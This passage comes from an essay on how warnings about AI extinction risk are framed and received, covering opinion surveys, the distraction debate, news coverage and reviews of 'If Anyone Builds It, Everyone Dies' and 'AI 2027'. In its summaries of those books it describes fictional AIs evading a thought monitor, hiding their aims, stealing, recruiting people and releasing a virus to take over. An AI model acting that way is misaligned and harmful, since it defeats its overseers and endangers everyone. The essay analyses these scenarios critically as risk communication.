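Weiss-Blatt traced the claim to opinion pieces in the *New York Times* and *Time*, and asked both to correct it. She also objected that AI Impacts took money from people worried about AI, which is a reason to check its work but does not show that the work is wrong. Raskin was more careful in at least one television interview. According to *Video Link*, a summary of the interview, he referred to nearly half of the researchers in a survey and to "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". AI Impacts later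 surveyed 2,778 researchers, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes new headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

### Before and after a warning

Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* reports an early test of whether such warnings work. The Observatory, which wants the public to know more about existential risks, ran ten online surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered the same questions before and after watching a video or reading an article. The videos were a CNN report on Hawking's warning and a compilation of Musk's warnings with "LAST WARNING" in the title. The articles came from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

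On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards. The increase was 4.8 percentage points larger for videos than for articles. Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in that time. At first, more than 90% left out AI and robots, and typically named events such as climate change, asteroids or pandemics. Afterwards, 40% added AI or moved it up their list, and this share ranged from 26% to 64% across individual surveys.

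This is a pre/post survey without a control group, and the two sets of questions were only minutes apart. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will almost certainly think of AI when the next question is about extinction. The Observatory did not check later whether people still gave the same answers. Its comparison of formats also cannot show that video is more persuasive than print, because the videos featured Musk and Hawking.

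The 40% is also hard to interpret because the Observatory counted every upward move as a success and every downward move as no effect. If people gave slightly different answers the second time, some would move up by chance, and the Observatory would have counted them as more aware.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her collaborator Nathan Young asked about 570 Americans, in four rounds, how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then read one short argument and gave a new estimate. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The Observatory's method would count the arguments as having worked on the 20% who raised their estimate. But the average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it,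 a gap this large between the two groups would still appear about 7% of the time.

Counterarguments made a bigger difference. In the first version, Grace and Young printed objections under each argument. For example, the "second species" argument is that humans dominate other animals because humans are cleverer, so a cleverer AI would dominate humans. One objection is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. With the objections, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When Grace and Young removed the objections, estimates rose on average.

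This is the poll's most relevant result for comparing sensational and measured framing, because a measured warning includes objections. It suggests that an honest summary of both sides can leave readers less worried than they were before. But only 40 people saw the objections, and they weren't randomly chosen, since the objections appeared in some rounds and not in others. A proper test would randomly assign people to the two versions in the same survey.

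The poll's results also give reasons to doubt that people's estimates mean very much. One of the eleven texts was a decoy, introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but arguing only that AI would contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Estimates also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button.

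The argument from expert opinion, which Harris and Raskin had relied on, did worst, probably because it gave the experts' estimates as 0.4% to 5%, while participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. Participants became less worried when they learned that experts were less worried than they were. A speaker who quotes a 5% risk as a warning may therefore make an audience less concerned.

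### The distraction hypothesis, step by step

In June 2023 the scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna, a sociologist who studies the labour behind AI, and Bender gave a fuller version of the case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which the magazine printed under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". Together they make the following argument:

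1. AI already does serious harm. Hanna and Bender mention wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their workers.
2. The danger of extinction is speculative or imaginary. Hanna and Bender compare chatbots to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that cannot understand or reason.
3. Talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. The editorial likens it to a magician's sleight of hand.
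4. AI companies gain from this. According to the editorial, the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".
5. Public debate and regulation should therefore concentrate on present harms.

The claim about present harm is the least controversial, and the pause letter's signatories accepted much of it. Whether extinction is a real possibility depends on what machines will be able to do, which public surveys can't settle. Hanna and Bender describe the chatbots of 2023, but most of the warnings were about later systems. Bostrom's argument also doesn't require a machine to understand anything in their sense.

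Some circumstantial evidence supports the claim about companies. Tech Policy Press noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the one-sentence statement soon after suggesting that European regulation might force his company to leave Europe. The regulation covered present concerns such as copyright, privacy and policing. Hanna and Bender complain that the voluntary promises AI companies made to President Biden that summer were toothless and hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of real ones.

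But this suspicion doesn't fit the pause letter well, because its signatories wanted AI companies to stop their most advanced work and governments to step in if the companies refused. Some readers suspected instead that companies that had fallen behind wanted time to catch up. Any of these suspicions could be correct without affecting whether the warnings are true.

The argument depends most on the idea that one concern pushes out another. Critics usually asserted this without evidence. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, for example, describes a paper that accuses industry leaders of monopolising the discussion and blames reporters for inviting them to. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers did suggest a mechanism in the magazine *Noema*. They wrote that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one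 another about where to direct it. That is true, but attention to extinction might come at the expense of sport or celebrity news, and might even make people more interested in the other things AI can do.

### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price gave the most detailed reply to *Nature*, first with Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and then alone in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). The second title is a slogan for a basic rule of safety, which is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

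Price illustrates the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals on its rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management claimed to aim for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per launch, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a much stricter standard, taken roughly from commercial aviation, of at most 1 in 10 million, which would still mean 800 expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

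Price therefore argues that the two sides do not have the same burden of proof. A court demands more of the prosecution because it would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. A hospital would rather admit ten people with indigestion than send home one with a heart attack. Price does not claim that extinction is likely, but he thinks anyone who wants to set aside the risk has to be extremely confident, and he doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise for that.

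One objection is that this rule would let anyone stop anything by inventing a terrible enough outcome. Price replies that the probabilities people have claimed for AI are far from tiny, and that some come from leading scientists. But those probabilities are personal judgements, and AI Impacts' surveys show that they change easily with the wording of a question. The rule gives a stronger reason to investigate the risk than to choose any particular response to it. Yudkowsky's proposal, for instance, carries its own risk of nuclear war, which he would also have to take seriously under the same rule.

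Price's rule also doesn't answer the claim about attention. If warnings about extinction did prevent governments from dealing with wrongful arrests, they would do harm even if they were justified. Price thinks this is a false choice, because regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk and early decisions about a technology can limit later ones. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for *Time*, Brauner and Chan (2023) also wanted people to discuss both. Experiments can test whether people can do so without neglecting one.

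### Three experiments on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported the first large test of the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ in subject but not in style. Their experiments therefore test the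 effect of reading about extinction more than the effect of the sensational way people often present it.

Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks (including bias, misinformation and job losses) and benefits. In the first study, they rated from 1 to 5 how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined different judgements, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened, both from 1 to 10. The third study included all of these questions.

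The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would normally look significant by chance. The adjusted *p* values correct for this. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05 to call a result significant.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
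|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
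| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This is better evidence than the Observatory's that warnings affect opinion, because the experiments compared people who saw the headlines with people who saw none. They did not test whether the effect lasted.

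If the warnings distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. Ratings rose in six of the table's seven rows on immediate risks, though only one of those increases was statistically significant after adjustment.

The exception is the perceived impact of immediate risks in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale. The adjusted *p* value was 0.051, and missing the usual limit of 0.05 so narrowly does not make the result meaningless. Critics would also predict such a drop, since a biased hiring program may seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction.

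This drop in perceived impact may matter less than it seems. The same participants tended to rate immediate risks as more likely, so their overall concern may have hardly changed. For example, if someone initially rated both likelihood and impact at 7 (an invented figure), and concern is roughly the product of the two, the headlines would change it from 49 to about 48 (7.36 × 6.58). More importantly, the third study asked more people and found a slight rise in perceived impact. Its published figures imply that the true effect was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely, but a small one is possible. However, the third study had no British participants, so nobody has repeated the British half of the second.

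The impact scale may also be a weak measure. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, which is strange because existential risks include the end of humanity. They may have put everything serious near the top of the scale. Every group also rated both kinds of risk, so the questions reminded even the control group of catastrophe. This could have hidden part of any distraction from immediate risks.

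Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, is more cautious than their title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says, fairly, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. In every group, participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

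### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals thought after seeing one set of headlines, so the distraction hypothesis could still be right about institutions even if it is wrong about readers. A person can worry about two things at once more easily than an institution can attend to both, because newspapers have limited front-page space, parliamentary committees hold a limited number of hearings, and foundations have limited budgets.

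Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) provide some evidence about newsrooms in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by national news outlets in 27 countries, and used the language model GPT-4o to identify the harms in each. They found harms in 16,312 articles, and an article could count in more than one category of harm.

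| Category of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk was therefore a minor theme in the period when critics said it dominated the discussion. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), and European and Middle Eastern outlets more than those elsewhere, but it came up far less often than jobs, privacy and discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. Both findings can be true if most coverage of AI's harms is not alarmist.

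The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o put about 15% of a test sample into a plainly wrong category, and paywalls and missing pages kept Allaham and colleagues from reading almost three-quarters of the articles they had selected. These problems are unlikely to have hidden a majority of articles about extinction. A bigger limitation is that the count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on an inside page. Like Fast and Horvitz's count, it also cannot show whether one worry displaced another. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same outlets before and after the spring of 2023 and allow for the general growth in AI coverage.

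Governments responded to both existential risk and the present harms of AI. At the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs at length. The summit and the order therefore give mixed evidence on whether the extinction warnings distracted governments from present harms.

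Funding for groups that work on present harms did not collapse either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year. The foundation's yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, though, and these groups might have received more without the warnings.

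## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its rivals, 2025–2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the United States on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. MIRI mostly did technical research on how to build superintelligence safely until about 2022, and since then it has mostly warned people not to build it. Yudkowsky had already made the case in his essay for *Time* and his TED talk, but both were short. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described the book as about 60,000 words for a broad audience.

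The book's main claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. MIRI (2025) repeated this claim in an appeal to donors, along with the book's next sentence, "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

### Grown, not crafted

Much of the argument resembles Bostrom's, but Yudkowsky and Soares start from the way companies now make AI. Engineers use an automated process to adjust billions or trillions of numbers until a language model's answers score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from the numbers why the model answers as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted".

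Training rewards what a system does, so it favours any inner drive that produces the right behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which in effect trained people to pass on their genes. People developed a taste for sweet food, which led them to ice cream, and a sex drive, which they can now satisfy without having children by using contraception. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might want something that merely coincided with helpfulness during training, and it would pursue that instead once it had more options.

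From there the argument follows Bostrom's, in which a superintelligence takes the resources people need to live. Engineers could not learn from the mistake, because nobody would be left to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty that bans further AI progress. Governments would monitor large collections of AI chips, outlaw research that makes AI cheaper to train and, as Yudkowsky had proposed in *Time*, bomb data centres as a last resort.

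The book's argument relies heavily on a comparison with evolution. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a collection of responses compiled by a blogger who admired the book, reports that the philosopher William MacAskill thought the comparison one of its worst parts. Evolution is one example of a blind process whose products came to want something other than what it selected for. It suggests that this can happen, but gives little idea of how far an AI's wants would drift when its makers can test it, look inside it and retrain it.

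### What the stories do

Most chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* open with a parable. In one, gods play a game in which each creates a species, and the god of early humans announces that he has nearly won. The other gods see that humans have no claws, armour or poison. One objects that a creature can't think its way into orbit, since nothing in its body makes rocket fuel. The parable is for readers who assume that a machine that only thinks could never do much in the physical world. It isn't evidence that anyone will build a machine that thinks so well.

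Another parable is about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep its users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat cheerfully all day. With one complication, Mink prefers artificial conversation partners and has no use for people. Other complications make it prefer strings of nonsense or angry partners. Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to stop guessing what such a machine would prefer.

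Although *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that we can't predict what a superintelligent machine will want, it predicts that the machine won't want people around, because very few of the things it could want require living humans. This reasoning works if the machine's wants are more or less random, but companies try to shape them through training, and much of the disagreement about the book is over how much difference those efforts make.

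The middle part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. Its makers run it on all their computers at once to work on hard mathematical problems, while a smaller AI monitors its thoughts. Sable finds a way of thinking that the monitor doesn't recognise. It plants its new aims in the version the company releases to the public, and copies of that version steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and recruit people, some of whom believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable then releases a virus that seems like a mild cold but causes cancer a month later. To find cures, people give Sable more and more computing power, until it no longer needs them.

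The story is meant to answer readers who wonder how a program without a body could kill anyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares stress that it is only one example. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected that the story depends on a series of improbable events, which makes the full scenario very unlikely. Mowshowitz replied that Sable always has backup plans.

Invented numbers can illustrate both points. If a takeover needs six steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all six is about 1.6%. If the machine can try each step in three independent ways, its chance of completing a given step rises to 87.5% and its overall chance to about 45%. But the attempts are independent only if a failure doesn't alert anyone. Marcus expects people to notice the first attack and fight back, which would make every later step harder. Mowshowitz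 doubts that they would switch off their data centres in time.

### Blunt or careful

People who share Yudkowsky's worries disagree about whether he should express them so bluntly. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has argued with him for years, compares the two camps to progressive and centrist Democrats. The centrist camp thinks extreme claims put people off, and that some of those claims will turn out to be wrong. They would rather study AI as it becomes more powerful and ask for tougher measures if the evidence becomes more worrying. Yudkowsky thinks it sounds absurd to say AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits. He expects to win more people over by asking for a ban.

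Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on a trust that helps oversee the AI company Anthropic, thought the book's confidence went well beyond its evidence. He worried that this confidence would cause people to overlook other serious risks and would leave no room for AI's benefits. MacAskill and Clara Collier, an editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, both complained that the demand for a ban distracts from more achievable measures. Their complaint is another version of the distraction hypothesis, in which the neglected subject is a different way of preventing extinction.

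Part of the quarrel is about whether compromise would reduce the risk, rather than about publicity. A blogger called Nomads Vagabonds argued that anyone who expects an apocalypse should be ready to compromise, since even a 1% reduction in the risk would be worth having. Mowshowitz answered that this makes sense only if the compromises would help. Yudkowsky and Soares think moderate measures would barely change the outcome, so in their view toning down the message would gain almost nothing.

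The two camps are also mostly talking about different audiences. Bluntness could win over the public and still lose allies in companies and universities. Yudkowsky points to the public's dislike of AI to show that it is receptive, and Piper cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But people who worry about their jobs will not necessarily respond to a prediction of extinction. Piper says she has no idea who is right about public opinion. The earlier experiments don't settle the question either, because Hoes and Gilardi did not vary the tone of their headlines and Carpenter tested only small wording changes.

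Readers disagree about whether the book is blunt. In *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI employee who had not worked on the book called it "measured". Williams (2026), in *Book review*, on a British blog about sustainable living, called the title hyperbolic. Both have a point. The main text is measured in that it makes its claim conditional on the use of current techniques and answers some objections, but its prediction is still that everyone "will" die, and the title leaves out the condition. The American subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, and the British one is the milder *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*.

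News outlets simplified the argument further. *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, on the Swiss site Watson, said that according to the book, superintelligence necessarily leads to extinction. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, ran its review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under a headline about the "destructive potential of sentient AI". But the reviewer reported that today's AI is not sentient, and the book's argument, like Bostrom's, doesn't depend on sentience.

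### Sales and endorsements

The book appeared on the *New York Times* bestseller list of 5 October 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reported that it ranked seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction. It had also reached eighth in nonfiction on Apple Books, and second in Britain. MIRI (2026) reports that the *New Yorker*, the *Guardian* and the audiobook company Audible named it among the best books of 2025, and that Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian translations were on sale by March 2026.

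None of these rankings gives the number of copies sold, and they partly reflect an organised campaign. MIRI told its supporters that the book might not have reached the list without their help, and the LessWrong post celebrates a result that much of the site's community had "tried really hard" to bring about. As in the invented town, worried people bought the book. On its first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, offered 1,000 free e-books to anyone who wanted to send one to a friend. MIRI says that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned, so profit was evidently not the aim.

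*All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a page on the book's website, collects endorsements from Tegmark, Tim Urban, Huw Price and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, among others. Not all the endorsers agree with the book. The retired general Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, says he doubts that AI is heading towards human extinction. The actor Patton Oswalt calls the book a "handy survival guide" and says it is too late to stop AI, though its authors wrote it because they think people can still stop AI and must do so to survive.

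There are some signs that the book has influenced politicians in Washington. According to MIRI, the Democratic congressman Brad Sherman held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026 and referred to the book when he announced a bill on keeping AI under control. MIRI also says that members of Congress told it the book had affected their thinking. That account is second-hand, MIRI promoted the book, and the members may have been speaking out of politeness.

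### What reviewers objected to

Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that its goals would almost surely lead it to do so as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Piper wrote in *The Argument* that they also rely on two important premises that they hardly defend. One is that nobody could soon build a system that is superintelligent at answering questions but has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that it makes no sense to wait for clearer warning signs.

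She readily accepts that a superintelligence could defeat people. She expects human plans to trap one to fail, much as small children fail when they lie to one parent about what the other said, not realising that their parents can text each other. But she thinks most intelligent critics are imagining a much better version of ChatGPT, not a Skynet that people would have to outwit. She partly answers them by pointing out that companies are already building AI agents that act independently and want to sell them as employees. Someone will therefore probably try to build a machine with goals, even if a safer kind is possible.

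Piper remained unsure after reading the book whether people could shape what an AI wants, but she concluded that no company should be allowed to build superintelligence. Marcus called the book deeply flawed but agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that governments should worry more. A reader can reject "everyone dies" and accept "don't build it" without contradiction, since a one in five chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop for most people. The exact probability matters more for the threat to bomb data centres, which is much harder to defend if the risk is 5% than if it is 95%.

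Other critics noticed that the book moves from a claim about building superintelligence "with current techniques" to a claim about "ever" building it. A company that built one tomorrow would have only today's methods and understanding, but if the first one arrives after years of steadily improving AI, researchers may know far more and may have capable machines to help them. Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim that none of this would be enough. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, expects such changes to matter. He called the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the danger for general readers, but would tell people to skip the third part, on what to do.

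Collier made a related objection, arguing that if progress is gradual, people will have more than one chance to get it right. Jeffrey Ladish, another AI safety researcher, thought she had misread the book but conceded a similar point. He said the gap between the village idiot and Einstein, which Bostrom drew as tiny in his TED talk, has turned out to be much wider than Yudkowsky expected. AI has now spent years between those levels, and systems in that range might help with alignment research. Mowshowitz calls this a major source of hope, though he expects the period to last years, not decades.

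Collier also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to change their minds. Yudkowsky developed his argument when he expected people to write AI by hand, and he has reached the same conclusion about language models, which learn from human writing and might pick up human values from it. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied in the discussion under MIRI's appeal for donations. He said that the type of AI had never been crucial, and that systems nobody designed in detail give even less reason for confidence. He compared the forecast to playing a chess program, whose moves a human can't predict but against which a human can be sure of losing. Another participant answered that Sabien was defending the modest claim that superintelligence would be hard to make safe, while the book predicts that it would kill everyone. The chess comparison doesn't support that stronger prediction either, since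 it assumes that people and the machine are opponents.

Some critics disliked the parables. The programmer John Pressman wrote that a real and urgent threat "does not begin with Once Upon a Time". Piper found most of them exasperating because they tend to be dialogues between one character who agrees with the authors and one who doesn't. But Stephen Fry praised the authors' "brilliant gift for analogy, metaphor and parable". In the introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares say they hope the stories will make some points more simply than argument could. If Green and Brock are right about absorption, a story could also make those points more persuasive, but a reader who spots the author's opinion in every line is unlikely to be absorbed.

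The last objections concern what Yudkowsky and Soares left out. Shlegeris thought they had ignored crucial counterarguments, and Marcus wanted more about alternatives to language models. The physicist Michael Nielsen recommended the book but thought that even an obedient superintelligence could be disastrous, as Tegmark's story of the Omega Team suggests. Defenders replied that a short book for beginners has to answer beginners' questions. Each chapter ends with a code that links to further arguments online. Piper usually found the missing steps there but doubted that many readers would look. Leaving out objections may also have made the book more persuasive, judging by the few people in Grace and Young's poll who read objections.

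### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* appeared online in April 2025, five months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before, and the blogger behind Slate Star Codex helped write it. *AI 2027* describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and both countries are afraid to slow down because they are racing each other. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest AI is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to carry on.

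*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the leading AI company continues development, the AI gains control of much of the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 it kills everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company goes back to an AI whose reasoning people can follow, and humanity survives, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

Sable has to hack, steal and cause an epidemic before people depend on it, whereas in *AI 2027* people hand control to machines because they find them useful and fear falling behind, much as Butler had imagined in 1863. *AI 2027* is also easier to test than the book, because readers can check its timeline against the news, while Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors treated 2027 as a plausible date more than a firm prediction, and have revised their forecasts several times. In his endorsement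 of the rival book, Kokotajlo says he is 70% confident that readers will one day admit they should have listened.

### Three books with other worries

Some popular writers on AI in these years did not think superintelligence was the main problem. *AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is largely about AI that doesn't work. They are especially critical of software marketed as predicting what will happen to particular people, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job. They argue that such things depend on accidents and other people's decisions, which no amount of data about the person will reveal. One of their examples is a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did only somewhat better than a coin toss. They give extinction its own chapter, and are more worried about what people will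 do with AI than about what it might do by itself.

Bender and Hanna published *The AI Con* in May 2025. They regard "AI" as a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies. They argue that people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction spread the same hype, because both greatly exaggerate the machines' power. They worry that employers will use this hype to cut jobs and pay, and that governments will offer poor people a chatbot in place of a teacher or a doctor. Their advice includes refusing to use such products and making fun of them.

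The claim that AI is weak has become harder to defend since then. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien point to AI agents doing programming tasks that used to take people hours. But an AI can be very good at programming and still be a bad substitute for a doctor, so much of what Bender and Hanna say about employers and public services could be right even if they underestimate the technology.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, also from May 2025, is a reported history of OpenAI. Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took other people's land and labour and called it progress. She describes Kenyan workers who read violent and sexual text for low pay to help make ChatGPT safer, and Chileans who fought a data centre because of the water it would use. She later acknowledged that one comparison greatly overstated this water use, apparently because of a mistake over units. Hao describes how OpenAI's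 leaders used the danger of AI in the wrong hands as a reason to build it first. If she is right, warnings like Bostrom's helped start the race that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

| Work | What the public should worry about | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | A superintelligence with goals nobody chose kills everyone | A worldwide ban |
| *AI 2027* | A race leads people to trust machines they can't control, or leaves a few people in charge | More openness and caution while there is time |
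| *AI Snake Oil* | Institutions make decisions about people with AI that doesn't work | Tests of what each product can do, and limits on its use |
| *The AI Con* | Employers and governments use hype to replace people with poor imitations | Refusal, ridicule and stronger rights for workers |
| *Empire of AI* | A few companies take labour, data, water and power from everyone else | Wider public control over how companies develop AI |

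Some of these worries are more compatible than their authors' quarrels suggest. A government could ban superintelligence and also stop courts from relying on bad predictions. The two sides disagree mainly about how powerful AI is likely to become and whom to trust. In *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!*, Garrison Lovely (2026) announced a book that tries to join them. He thinks AI companies are racing to replace people, which will lead to dystopia if the machines obey and doom if they don't. *Obsolete* also discusses whether science fiction distracts people from present harms. Lovely promoted the book together with a national walkout against AI planned for 20 October.

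### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tried to measure how hearing the book's case affects people's views. Soares spoke at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. One objection was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

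About 180 people came to the event. Before and after it, they could scan a code and answer questions anonymously. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies continue largely unimpeded. Of these people, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

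The median answer moved from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher estimate afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 did not change theirs. The share who were very or completely confident in their answer rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%.

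Respondents chose one of seven percentage ranges. To calculate the mean, Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range: 2.5, 12.5, 30, 50, 70, 87.5 or 97.5. If someone's private estimate rose from 59% to 61%, it therefore counts as a rise of 20 points, while a rise from 41% to 59% counts as no change.

A few people must have raised their estimates by two bins or more. The mean rose by 6.4 points, or about 570 points in total across the 89 people. If the 29 people who went up had each moved one 20-point step and the 6 who went down had each moved only 10 points, the smallest step on the scale, the total would have been 520. The median rose by 20 points, but that is the smallest amount a median in the middle of this scale can move. The number of people who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 51 before the event to 58 afterwards.

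After the event, Kestin and Soares also asked people how much they had previously heard or read about the subject. The table shows their percentages as numbers of people.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Higher | Same | Lower | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not given |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
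| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. Only ten people described themselves as experts. None of them became more worried, but the apparent fall in their worry comes from two people, so this is weak evidence for a cautious tone. Participants were also asked how familiar they were with the subject after the talk, which is another weakness. Those surprised by the talk might have understated what they knew before, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are.

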